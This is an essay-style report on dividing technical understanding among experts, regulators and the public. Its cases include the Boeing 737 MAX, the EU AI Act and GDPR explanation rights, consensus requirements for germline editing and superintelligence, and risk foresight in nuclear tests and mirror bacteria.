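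Boeing's designers had most of the relevant facts about MCAS, but those facts were scattered among them. An early version of MCAS worked only at high speed, needed a second kind of measurement to confirm the first, and could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the second measurement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. An engineer had asked in 2015 whether one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. Yet the chief project engineer approved it without fully understanding it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). He told the committee that he had not known it depended on a single sensor.

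The designers also assumed that pilots who had never heard of MCAS would recognise a malfunction within seconds and correct it. A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to do so in a simulator, Business Jet Traveler reports. He judged the result "catastrophic", but Boeing kept this from the FAA, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

The FAA's knowledge was also divided. Boeing employees carried out some of the certification work on the agency's behalf, as Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes. The FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful. But key certification engineers, and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed, told the Department of Transportation's inspector general they had not known. The FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the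 pilots' manual.

Before the first crash, most pilots who flew the MAX did not know that MCAS existed. A warning that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed would have given them a clue. The warning was supposed to be standard, but Business Jet Traveler reports that it did not work on about 80% of the fleet. A supplier's software had made it depend on an optional display that most airlines had not bought.

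These gaps made each other worse. The designers counted on the pilots to deal with a failure, and the pilots counted on learning from the manual what could fail. The FAA staff responsible for training relied on an outdated description of MCAS from Boeing. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to respond to a malfunction, but this knowledge did not make up for the design. The Ethiopian pilots, who by then knew about MCAS, cut the power to the motor that moved the tail, as instructed, but at the speed they had reached they couldn't move the tail back by hand.

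The committee's report, which its Democratic staff wrote, blames a combination of faulty assumptions by engineers, secrecy by managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. Although the case resembles Perrow's accidents, he was most concerned with interactions that nobody could have foreseen, and a Boeing engineer had already asked about this one. The case is better evidence about how to divide understanding than against dividing it. When one group changes its part, everyone who relied on the old version has to hear about it, and somebody has to be responsible for how the change affects the whole aircraft.

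Honesty mattered too, because Boeing had a commercial reason to keep pilot training short, and passengers couldn't apply anything like Anderson's criteria to facts Boeing had withheld. Boeing has since changed MCAS to compare both sensors, and in December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information to the FAA.

### What European law asks of each role

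The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out what different people should be able to understand about "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to choose job applicants. Article 13 requires the supplier to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to provide instructions that set out its abilities, limits, accuracy and foreseeable risks. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its relevant abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and override or stop it.

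Under Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, anyone significantly harmed by a decision may demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision from the organisation that made it. The law mainly requires what this report calls operational understanding from users and overseers, and less than that from the people affected.

Most of these duties do not yet apply. After a European Commission proposal in November 2025, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14 and the other main rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. According to the regulation, technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Even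 after those dates, a company may keep selling a model that was already on the market without meeting the new duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The regulation also weakened a duty that already applied. Companies used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it, and now they have to take measures to support such knowledge. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes this change as a softening.

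The regulation did not postpone Article 86, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed, so it is doubtful whether anyone can enforce it before December 2027. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, also points out that the organisation giving the explanation is supposed to get its information from the supplier's instructions under Article 13, which suppliers do not yet have to provide.

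For now, an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people more help. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet ran an automated credit check on her. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that made her look very creditworthy. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that the GDPR gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data.

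The court held that a company can't satisfy this right by handing over an algorithm or describing every step of the calculation, because the customer would understand neither. It might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. If the company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see. The customer can rely on somebody who has the power to check, much as Hardwig's patient relies on other doctors to vouch for a specialist. The ruling applies now, although White & Case noted in 2026 that the EU was still negotiating amendments to the GDPR.

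A company that does not understand its own system could still tell a customer what would have changed the result, by running the system again with different data. If the system is a large neural network, describing the principles it applied may be much harder. The court ruled that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining, and seems to have assumed that someone at the company can find the explanation.

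### When no expert understands

Sometimes nobody can explain how a technology works. Suppose a patient trusts a doctor, who trusts a regulator, who trusts the engineers who trained a diagnostic network. If the engineers have tested the network on thousands of similar patients, the chain ends with people who have the evidence, as Hardwig says it must. Their test results support the claim that the network is usually right, just as trials can support the claim that a drug works when nobody can explain how.

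The patient may need to know something else, such as whether the network will fail on a combination of illnesses that was absent from the tests. If only knowledge of the network's inner workings could settle this, and the engineers lack that knowledge, nobody in the chain can answer the question. The doctor, the regulator and the engineers may all be honest and competent, and each may have good reason to trust the next, but trusting someone adds nothing to the evidence that person has. Honest engineers can only report that they don't know. A regulator can act on that report, for example by limiting the network to the kinds of patients in the tests, but it still can't assure the patient that the network would handle the untested combination correctly.

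The engineers also cannot simply share out the work of understanding the network, as the physicists shared out their photographs. Training does not divide a network into modules with written specifications. Unless interpretability researchers can find parts that people can study separately, a larger team may not help much.

Wood and Rebera think people can often use opaque systems responsibly if they have good judgment and know at least roughly what the system does. They point out that a targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier but fail to account for a moral reason not to attack, which a well-trained officer would see. Relying on the user's judgment is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it only catches those the user can see in time.

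Boeing could have prevented the 737 MAX crashes by taking one engineer's question seriously and telling the regulator and the pilots what it knew about MCAS. But fuller disclosure and a longer manual won't protect passengers if no engineer knows what could make a component fail.

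## The case for requiring both expert knowledge and public agreement

Passengers who learned that no engineer could vouch for a component might insist that somebody establish that the aircraft is safe. They might also demand a say in whether to accept any remaining risk. A double condition requires both expert knowledge that a technology is safe and public agreement to its remaining risks before it may go ahead. The first requirement guards against ignorance among the makers, and the second against risks that people never agreed to.

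In December 2015 participants at an international summit in Washington, D.C., discussed germline editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that children inherit the change and can pass it on. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the summit's organisers called any clinical use irresponsible until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy, "based on appropriate understanding and balancing of risks, potential benefits, and alternatives". They also required "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

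Ten years later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, applied a similar rule in its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement called for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would remain at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will build such AI "safely and controllably" and the project has "strong public buy-in".

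The two rules apply at different steps. The summit's organisers wanted laboratory research on embryos to continue, as long as nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. Their condition covers the first clinical trial as well as later treatment. The superintelligence statement covers development itself, presumably because a superintelligent system, unlike an embryo in a dish, might harm people outside the laboratory.

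Both rules require the public to agree but not to understand. If everyone in a country approved of germline editing because a popular singer recommended it, that country would have a broad societal consensus. In *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus*, the philosopher Françoise Baylis (2017) quotes a stricter version from the geneticist Eric Lander, who sat with her on the summit's organising committee. He thought that permanently changing the DNA of the species "should require broad societal understanding and consent". In the committee's own condition, "understanding" appears only in the expert half, where it concerns risks, benefits and alternatives. The superintelligence statement doesn't contain the word, and scientists could in principle meet its first demand by agreeing, based on tests, that they could control a system they couldn't explain. Rules like these could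 therefore permit a technology the public doesn't understand, or block one it understands well and dislikes.

### What each rule would permit

A government could require both expert knowledge and public agreement, only one of them, or neither. Suppose a clinic wants to edit embryos, either to make children taller or to prevent Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal neurological disorder of early childhood. The table shows which proposals could go ahead under each rule.

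| Proposed edit | Both required | Expert knowledge only | Public agreement only | Neither required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents Tay-Sachs; experts know it is safe; public agrees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adds height; experts know it is safe; public objects | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prevents Tay-Sachs; safety unknown; public agrees | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adds height; safety unknown; public objects | No | No | No | Yes |

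The case for requiring both expert knowledge and public agreement is that either requirement alone would permit something it shouldn't. Public support for preventing Tay-Sachs doesn't protect a child from an edit that damages another gene. Similarly, proof that the height edit is safe doesn't settle whether parents should choose their children's height.

Requiring both expert and public approval blocks more harmful technologies, but also more good ones. Suppose that experts and the public each approve one in ten harmful technologies and eight in ten good ones. If their mistakes are independent, requiring both approvals lets through only one in a hundred harmful technologies, but only 64 in a hundred good ones. In practice their mistakes are probably linked, because people learn about risks largely from experts. If the public merely repeated the experts' verdict on safety, consulting it would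 catch none of their mistakes about safety and would help only with questions on which experts have no special authority.

Both rules also state what is necessary without saying what would be enough. The summit's organisers wrote "unless and until", and wanted regulatory oversight as well. Later documents on germline editing changed this. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* (2018) cites the German Ethics Council's observation that opinion had shifted. Germline editing had been ruled out until its risks were determined, but it was now considered "permissible if risks are accurately determined". The newer view makes knowing the risks sufficient rather than only necessary, which leaves the public with nothing to decide.

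### Eleven years of germline editing

The 2015 committee gave both scientific and social reasons for caution. An edit might miss its target or have different effects in people with different genes. Its effects would spread across borders and generations and be hard to remove. Edits available only to some people could deepen inequality. The committee judged that no proposed use yet met its conditions. It offered no direct evidence about public opinion, but noted that many nations banned the practice.

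Fourteen months later, a committee set up by two of the summit's four hosts, the US National Academy of Sciences and National Academy of Medicine, concluded that trials "should be permitted" for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. Baylis called this an about-face. The committee still wanted public discussion, but mainly about whether to extend germline editing from preventing disease to enhancing healthy people. She suspected that scientific prestige and a lucrative market had influenced the academies. She also noted that the reason might be less sinister, since most committee members had not signed the 2015 statement.

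In November 2018, just as a second summit was meeting in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) called his work irresponsible. It criticised the work's medical justification, design, protection of the people involved and secrecy, but did not mention societal consensus. The organisers still opposed trials for now, but thought it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards them. One of their criteria was "attention to societal effects", which researchers could satisfy without anyone's agreement.

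Yet many of He Jiankui's critics accused him of violating the 2015 consensus. According to Baylis's 2019 essay *Human Genome Editing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, those who invoked the need for broad societal consensus included David Baltimore, who chaired both summits. A few weeks after the second summit, the presidents of three academies called in the journal *Science* for broad *scientific* consensus instead. They wanted society to help decide how best to proceed, but not whether to proceed. The 2015 condition never had legal force. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019, and he has since been released.

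That year, a group of scientists and ethicists tried to restore the requirement for public agreement by calling for a global moratorium. The group included Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, two pioneers of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, according to *A virtual deliberative public engagement study on heritable genome editing*. They recommended that a country allow germline editing only after it had established "broad societal consensus in the nation". A national consensus is easier to imagine than a global one, but people in other countries whose descendants might inherit the change would have no say.

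The third summit, in London in 2023, declared that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". In its *Dispatch from the Gene Editing Summit*, the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against the practice, welcomed the organisers' view that public debate was important for resolving "whether" anyone should use it. But the Center noted that the phrase "broad societal consensus" was missing. Leaving it out changed the rule considerably, because a country can meet a requirement for debate even if the debate ends in bitter disagreement.

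In May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing, which they reaffirmed that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*. Their conditions for lifting it included robust governance, a compelling medical justification and proof of safety over several generations, including long-term data from other primates. They warned about damage to human dignity and equality but did not make public agreement a condition. With a fixed period, everyone knows when to revisit the question, but people may be no better informed by then.

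CRISPR normally cuts both strands of the DNA, which in embryos can cause large unintended changes, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome. Base editing, a newer method, changes a single letter instead. Hunt's *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* describes two studies from 2026 in which teams led by Kathy Niakan at Cambridge and Dietrich Egli at Columbia used base editing on donated embryos. Both found less risk of chromosomal damage, but some embryos ended up with a mixture of edited and unedited cells, and both teams found changes in places they had not targeted. Egli described the work as being at an early stage, with a long way to go.

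Some companies want to move faster. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that Origin Genomics, a New York start-up, hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. A laboratory can plan its next safety experiment and raise money for it, but it is much less clear what the next step towards societal consensus would be, or who should take it. If that continues, the requirement for expert knowledge may be met when public agreement has barely been attempted, and people will then be tempted to treat the need for public agreement as an obstacle.

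South Africa is taking some steps toward both expert knowledge and public agreement on heritable genome editing. In 2025 its National Health Research Ethics Council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its 2024 guidelines after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates asked for wider consultation. Participants in a national dialogue in Pretoria in October 2026 reached no decision about whether to permit heritable editing and called for broader public deliberation, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). The scientists who spoke also described an obstacle to expert knowledge. They can't confirm that every cell in an embryo has the right edit, because testing a few cells isn't enough and testing them all would destroy the embryo.

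### Can a society reach consensus?

Carolyn Riley Chapman, a bioethicist with a doctorate in genetics, doubts that society will ever reach a consensus on editing human embryos. In The Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don’t Expect ‘Broad Societal Consensus’*, she points out that people who believe an embryo has the moral status of a person will object to discarding the ones a clinic doesn't implant. Others worry that editing would devalue the lives of disabled people. Even supporters disagree about which diseases are serious enough to justify editing, and about whether a given change treats a disease or enhances a healthy child. She still wants everyone to have a chance to contribute, but expects governments, investors, scientists and well-organised wealthy groups to have most of the influence.

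The legal scholar Alta Charo, who helped to organise the second summit, made a related objection to a global consensus. She asked whether anyone would calculate it by majority, polling or voting, and concluded that it was "simply impossible". Her objection is harder to answer than Chapman's because, even if people agree more than Chapman expects, nobody could tell whether they agreed enough without a way to measure it.

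Baylis replies that consensus means neither unanimity nor majority rule. In 2017 she admitted she had no complete account of it, but she suggested learning from communities that make decisions this way. Quakers look for a shared sense of direction, which does not require every member to agree fully. In a Navajo practice, people discuss an issue until they are unanimous or the opponents no longer think their view worth pressing. Participants in a women's peace camp considered a decision consensual if nobody felt the others had misunderstood her position or denied it a proper hearing. Baylis thinks the process may matter more than the result, because people who seek consensus have to work together instead of competing for influence.

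These examples come mostly from small communities whose members expect to go on living or working together. It also matters what happens if people don't agree. When a village must decide where to dig a well, anyone who holds out goes thirsty along with everyone else. But if germline editing stays illegal until there is consensus, its opponents get what they want by holding out, so they have little reason to accept a decision to allow it.

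In a reply to Chapman's essay, Baylis offers two larger precedents, the rule against keeping human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days and the ban on reproductive cloning. She describes consensus as a fragile equilibrium that new events can upset. The 14-day rule fits that description, since the International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed its own version in 2021. But it is weaker evidence that a whole society can reach consensus by talking, because in Britain a government committee recommended the limit in 1984 and Parliament made it law in 1990 while some people still opposed all embryo research.

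Britain later used a similar procedure for mitochondrial donation. This technique moves the nuclear DNA from a woman's egg or embryo into a donor egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Girls born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria on to their own children. After scientific reviews and a public consultation, the House of Commons approved the technique in 2015 by 382 votes to 128. The regulator authorised its use the next year, and in 2025 doctors reported the first eight British births. A quarter of the votes were against it, so the technique was approved by majority rule rather than by consensus as Baylis defines it. Unlike the 2015 summit's condition, though, the British procedure had a clear test and a body entitled to apply it.

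Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, want consensus from a much smaller group. They think neither a moratorium nor ordinary law is likely to work, and propose that researchers, clinicians and others directly involved develop an "informed adaptive consensus" that can change with the evidence. This is more practical, and the participants would at least understand the subject. But it returns most of the decision to the people who would carry out the editing, which the demand for societal consensus was meant to prevent.

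### Enlightened democracy

*Regulating Genome Editing* (Cavaliere, Devolder and Giubilini, 2019) looks for a middle way between expert rule and Baylis's consensus. It first describes an "elitist" approach inspired by the psychologist Joshua Greene. Greene thinks that people from different moral communities often have conflicting intuitions about a dilemma, but could agree on a common standard if they set those intuitions aside and reasoned carefully. For him, that standard is utilitarian and counts everyone's happiness equally. Experts would therefore estimate which genome-editing rules would produce the most happiness, without having to ask people what they want.

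But the people who live under these rules would have no part in making them. Cavaliere and colleagues argue that the public may then lose trust in the rules and the experts, and ignore one or the other. They cite genetically modified food, where critics blamed governments and scientists for misjudging what worried the public. Even if the experts reached the right answer, they might be unable to put it into practice.

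The "democratic" approach has the opposite problem. Besides Baylis, its defenders include Sheila Jasanoff and colleagues, who complain that experts decide in advance which questions the public may discuss and dismiss any others as a failure to understand the science. Cavaliere and colleagues share some of this concern but think Jasanoff's group undervalues expertise, so people could make uninformed decisions. They object to Baylis's view because bringing together people with very different values may divide them further, and an apparent consensus may hide that powerful participants have silenced the rest.

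Their alternative, "enlightened democracy", has ordinary people and experts deliberate together. Participants must learn the basics of how genome editing works, what it could be used for, and its possible risks and benefits. They must know what the other participants want and how a decision would affect them, and must not rely on false beliefs. They must also be willing to give other people's wishes the same weight as their own. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls the preferences that survive such a process "tutored", as opposed to "raw".

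This would count public agreement only if the people who agreed knew what they were agreeing to, which neither double condition requires. A singer's recommendation would no longer be enough. The knowledge required is modest, closer to functional understanding than to design understanding, although it includes a little about how editing works.

But someone has to decide who knows enough. If the experts decide, they could exclude people for holding unwelcome opinions, as Jasanoff and colleagues fear. Only a few people would deliberate, as on a citizens' jury, and the millions who did not take part might not feel bound by their conclusion. Cavaliere and colleagues admit that disagreement may persist and that they have not worked out how the approach would operate in practice. The approach is more convincing as advice on how to consult people than as a test of whether society has agreed.

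### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released its statement on 22 October 2025. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported more than 15,000 signatures that day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon reported over 50,000. Later counts conflict. The institute's list of open letters gave 134,015 in June 2026, but the statement's website gave 71,390 in July, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. Even the higher count is only about one person in 60,000 worldwide, so polls are better evidence of what the public thinks.

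The Future of Life Institute had surveyed 2,000 American adults shortly before the launch. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), it reported that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until they had proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64% into 30% who said never and 34% who wanted proof of safety first. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the press, "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who did not choose the fastest option as an opponent of a race.

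The split shows that scientific agreement and public agreement are connected. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, many of the 34% might come to support it, which would make public agreement easier to reach. But the 30% who said never have given no sign that proof of safety would change their minds.

Supporters of the statement use different arguments to defend its requirements for expert knowledge and public agreement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" for a technology that its own developers say could cause human extinction. This is a good argument for requiring expert knowledge, but it doesn't address public agreement. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said the companies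 had never asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by one of the signatories, adds the fairness argument that, without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not everyone would share the benefits.

That last argument would still apply if the technology were safe. A system that obeyed its owners perfectly could make a few of them extremely powerful, and a scientific consensus that the system could be controlled would not make this acceptable to everyone else. This is probably the best reason to require public agreement, since people who cared only about extinction could leave the decision to a sufficiently cautious group of scientists.

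### Who would lift the ban?

A law based on the statement would need a test for "strong public buy-in", and recent poll results depend heavily on the question asked. In September 2026, 68% of likely American voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. In a Politico poll, 48% of Americans favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing, as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted to slow it down, and most also thought that the United States must develop it faster than China. In October, over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to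 Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

These results are good evidence that the public has not yet agreed to superintelligence, but they don't show how much support would count as agreement. If a future poll found 55% in favour, developers would treat that as public agreement, and their opponents would object that the country was divided.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, objected that any practical version of the statement would be much less pleasant to sign. He thought that enforcing it would require a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. Tegmark replied that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, similarly defends the statement as a way for people to learn how many others share their concern,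 and not as a detailed policy. That is a fair defence of a petition, but legislators who turned it into law would have to define its terms. They defined "child" by choosing an age, and could define "strong public buy-in" by choosing an electorate and a share of the vote, neither of which the statement specifies.

It also doesn't specify who would declare that either half has been met. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes how a ban might work. The proposal would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, require approval for those above 10²², and keep any group of more than 16 advanced chips (or their equivalent) in monitored facilities. An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A small council could respond quickly to new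 evidence, but two governments, one of which doesn't answer to voters, would then be judging the matter for the whole world.

Many people might prefer to leave the decision to scientists. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the course of advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, with national governments very close behind. About half of the respondents favoured scientific organisations of some kind. If people choose to delegate the decision, a vote to trust a particular body could satisfy the requirement for public agreement. Requiring both expert knowledge and public agreement would then be close to the division of knowledge that Hardwig defended.

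OpenAI has proposed something like a double condition, but its public half is incomplete. In *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, the company argues that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggests ways to measure the thresholds and proposes that the first test focus on whether people can monitor the models. It also writes that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but doesn't suggest how society would decide.

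The most serious objection is that requiring public agreement could create a permanent veto. A reader commenting on Zvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. The institute's own poll gives a rough idea of the difficulty. If the 30% who said never kept to their view, support could not rise above 70%. That would be just enough to meet a two-thirds threshold, but an 80% threshold would let a minority block superintelligence indefinitely, even if every scientist thought it safe.

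Some signatories would not mind that, and for a technology that might kill everyone, waiting too long is a much smaller mistake than going ahead too soon. That reasoning is weaker for an edit that prevents a fatal childhood disease, because children would keep being born with it while people tried to agree. Ball argued separately that a ban lasting until somebody proves safety might prevent the research needed to prove it. Zvi replied that the statement should stop only work with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence, and that nobody can strictly prove such a system safe, only reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

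Legislators could weaken the veto by setting dates to vote again, much as the 2015 committee wanted people to revisit germline editing regularly. They would still have to decide whose votes count. The British Parliament could reasonably settle whether British clinics may offer mitochondrial donation. But a decision in Washington or Beijing to build superintelligence could not settle the question for people in Lagos, who would face the same danger without having had a say.

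## Whether understanding can come before building

Any requirement that people understand a technology before it is built is hard to meet, because they can't examine it yet. Even if people in Lagos had a vote on superintelligence, for example, they would be voting on something nobody has built.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, thought we usually can't expect to understand a technology before it is built. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive.

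One of his examples was leaded petrol. In the 1920s companies began adding a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from knocking. Carmakers then designed engines that needed this fuel, and refiners planned their plants around it. When researchers later showed that lead from exhausts was harming children, governments could get rid of leaded petrol only by changing the cars and refineries too. The United States began doing this in the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

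Leaded petrol was controlled late despite early warnings. In 1925 several public health experts, including the physician Alice Hamilton, said that the additive could poison the public, but they couldn't prove it, and companies went on selling it. People who worry about a new technology may be right without having enough evidence to overrule a profitable business, so the dilemma is milder for a regulator willing to act on evidence short of proof.

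The dilemma is still a problem for any rule that requires understanding first. If people can learn what they need to know only by using a technology, a rule that forbids its use until they know will forbid it permanently. If the rule lets people use the technology in order to learn, they may learn too late to change it. The problem is worse for societal understanding than for creator understanding, because an engineer can often work out on paper how a device will behave, but nobody could have calculated in 2006 what smartphones would do to teenagers' friendships.

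Collingridge's answer was to make decisions that people can correct, instead of relying on foresight. Decision-makers should look for signs that they were wrong, and prefer options whose faults will show up quickly and cost little to fix. By this standard, a series of small power stations is better than one large station that takes ten years to build, because the owner can stop after the second if demand turns out to be low. Van de Poel's conditions about expanding gradually and being able to stop follow similar reasoning.

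This advice greatly reduces how much people must understand beforehand, but they still have to know which decisions they will be able to reverse. The carmakers of the 1920s probably did not think they were making an irreversible one. The advice also does not help with a mistake that nobody would survive to correct.

### Dangers foreseen on paper

The physicists who designed the first atomic bombs faced a possible mistake of that kind. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, and if enough of it stayed nearby to fuse more nitrogen, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and the first test went ahead in July 1945.

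The fullest early version of the calculation is Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to a region of hot air with the energy the region would lose as radiation. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacts much more readily than it probably does. Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. No bomb then under consideration could heat the air that much.

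This is creator understanding at its best, because the physicists identified a way their device could cause a disaster, worked out what would decide whether it happened, and used the assumptions most favorable to it in their calculation. But LA-602 dates from August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, so the people who ran the first test had to rely on earlier and rougher work. The report also says its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, which "makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

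A more recent warning came much earlier in a technology's development. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. But all known organisms build their proteins mainly from one form of amino acid and their DNA from one form of sugar. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so both might fail to attack it. It could still feed on nutrients that have no distinct mirror-image form. The scientists feared that such bacteria could spread through people, animals and plants with very little to stop them.

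They thought making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Some had been trying to make mirror cells themselves, including the biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up the work. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria or fund attempts to do so unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They did not want to stop research on individual mirror molecules, some of which could make long-lasting drugs.

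In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. But the scientists' warning has no legal force, and in January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists complained that the international community still had no plan to deal with the risk.

Mirror bacteria are therefore a partial exception to Collingridge's dilemma. Biologists foresaw a serious danger before any company had a product to defend or any patient depended on one. They could do so because they already knew a great deal about how immune systems recognise ordinary bacteria. But if everyone heeds their warning, nobody will find out for certain whether it was right. This kind of foresight is also better at showing that a technology may be dangerous than at showing that it is safe, because it is easier to find one plausible route to disaster than to rule out every route.

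### Castle Bravo

Los Alamos also produced a calculation that was badly wrong. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. About 40% of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, which the designers expected to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which they expected to do almost nothing. But fast neutrons from the explosion split the lithium-7 too, which produced much more tritium. According to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), the designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15.

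Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) call Castle Bravo the only American nuclear test that promptly harmed civilians. Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways a risk assessment can fail. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave out something important, or the calculation may contain a mistake. They count Castle Bravo as a failure of the model. The designers had the general physics right but decided to ignore a reaction that turned out to supply much of the energy, so rechecking their arithmetic would not have revealed the problem.

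These were some of the best physicists in the world, and they knew how much was at stake. An outsider comparing their work on lithium with their work on nitrogen could hardly have told which to trust. The important difference was that the designers survived their mistake about lithium-7 and could allow for it in later bombs, whereas they might not have survived a mistake about nitrogen.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

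Suppose an expert report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. As Ord and colleagues point out, that is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

The first part is the calculated risk multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. In their example, the argument looks very solid, so there is only a one in a thousand chance that it is flawed. They also put the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed at one in a thousand. The second part is then one in a million, a thousand times the risk in the report.

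The table keeps those two guesses and changes only the calculated risk.

| Risk according to the report | Full probability | Share due to a possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in a million | almost 100% |

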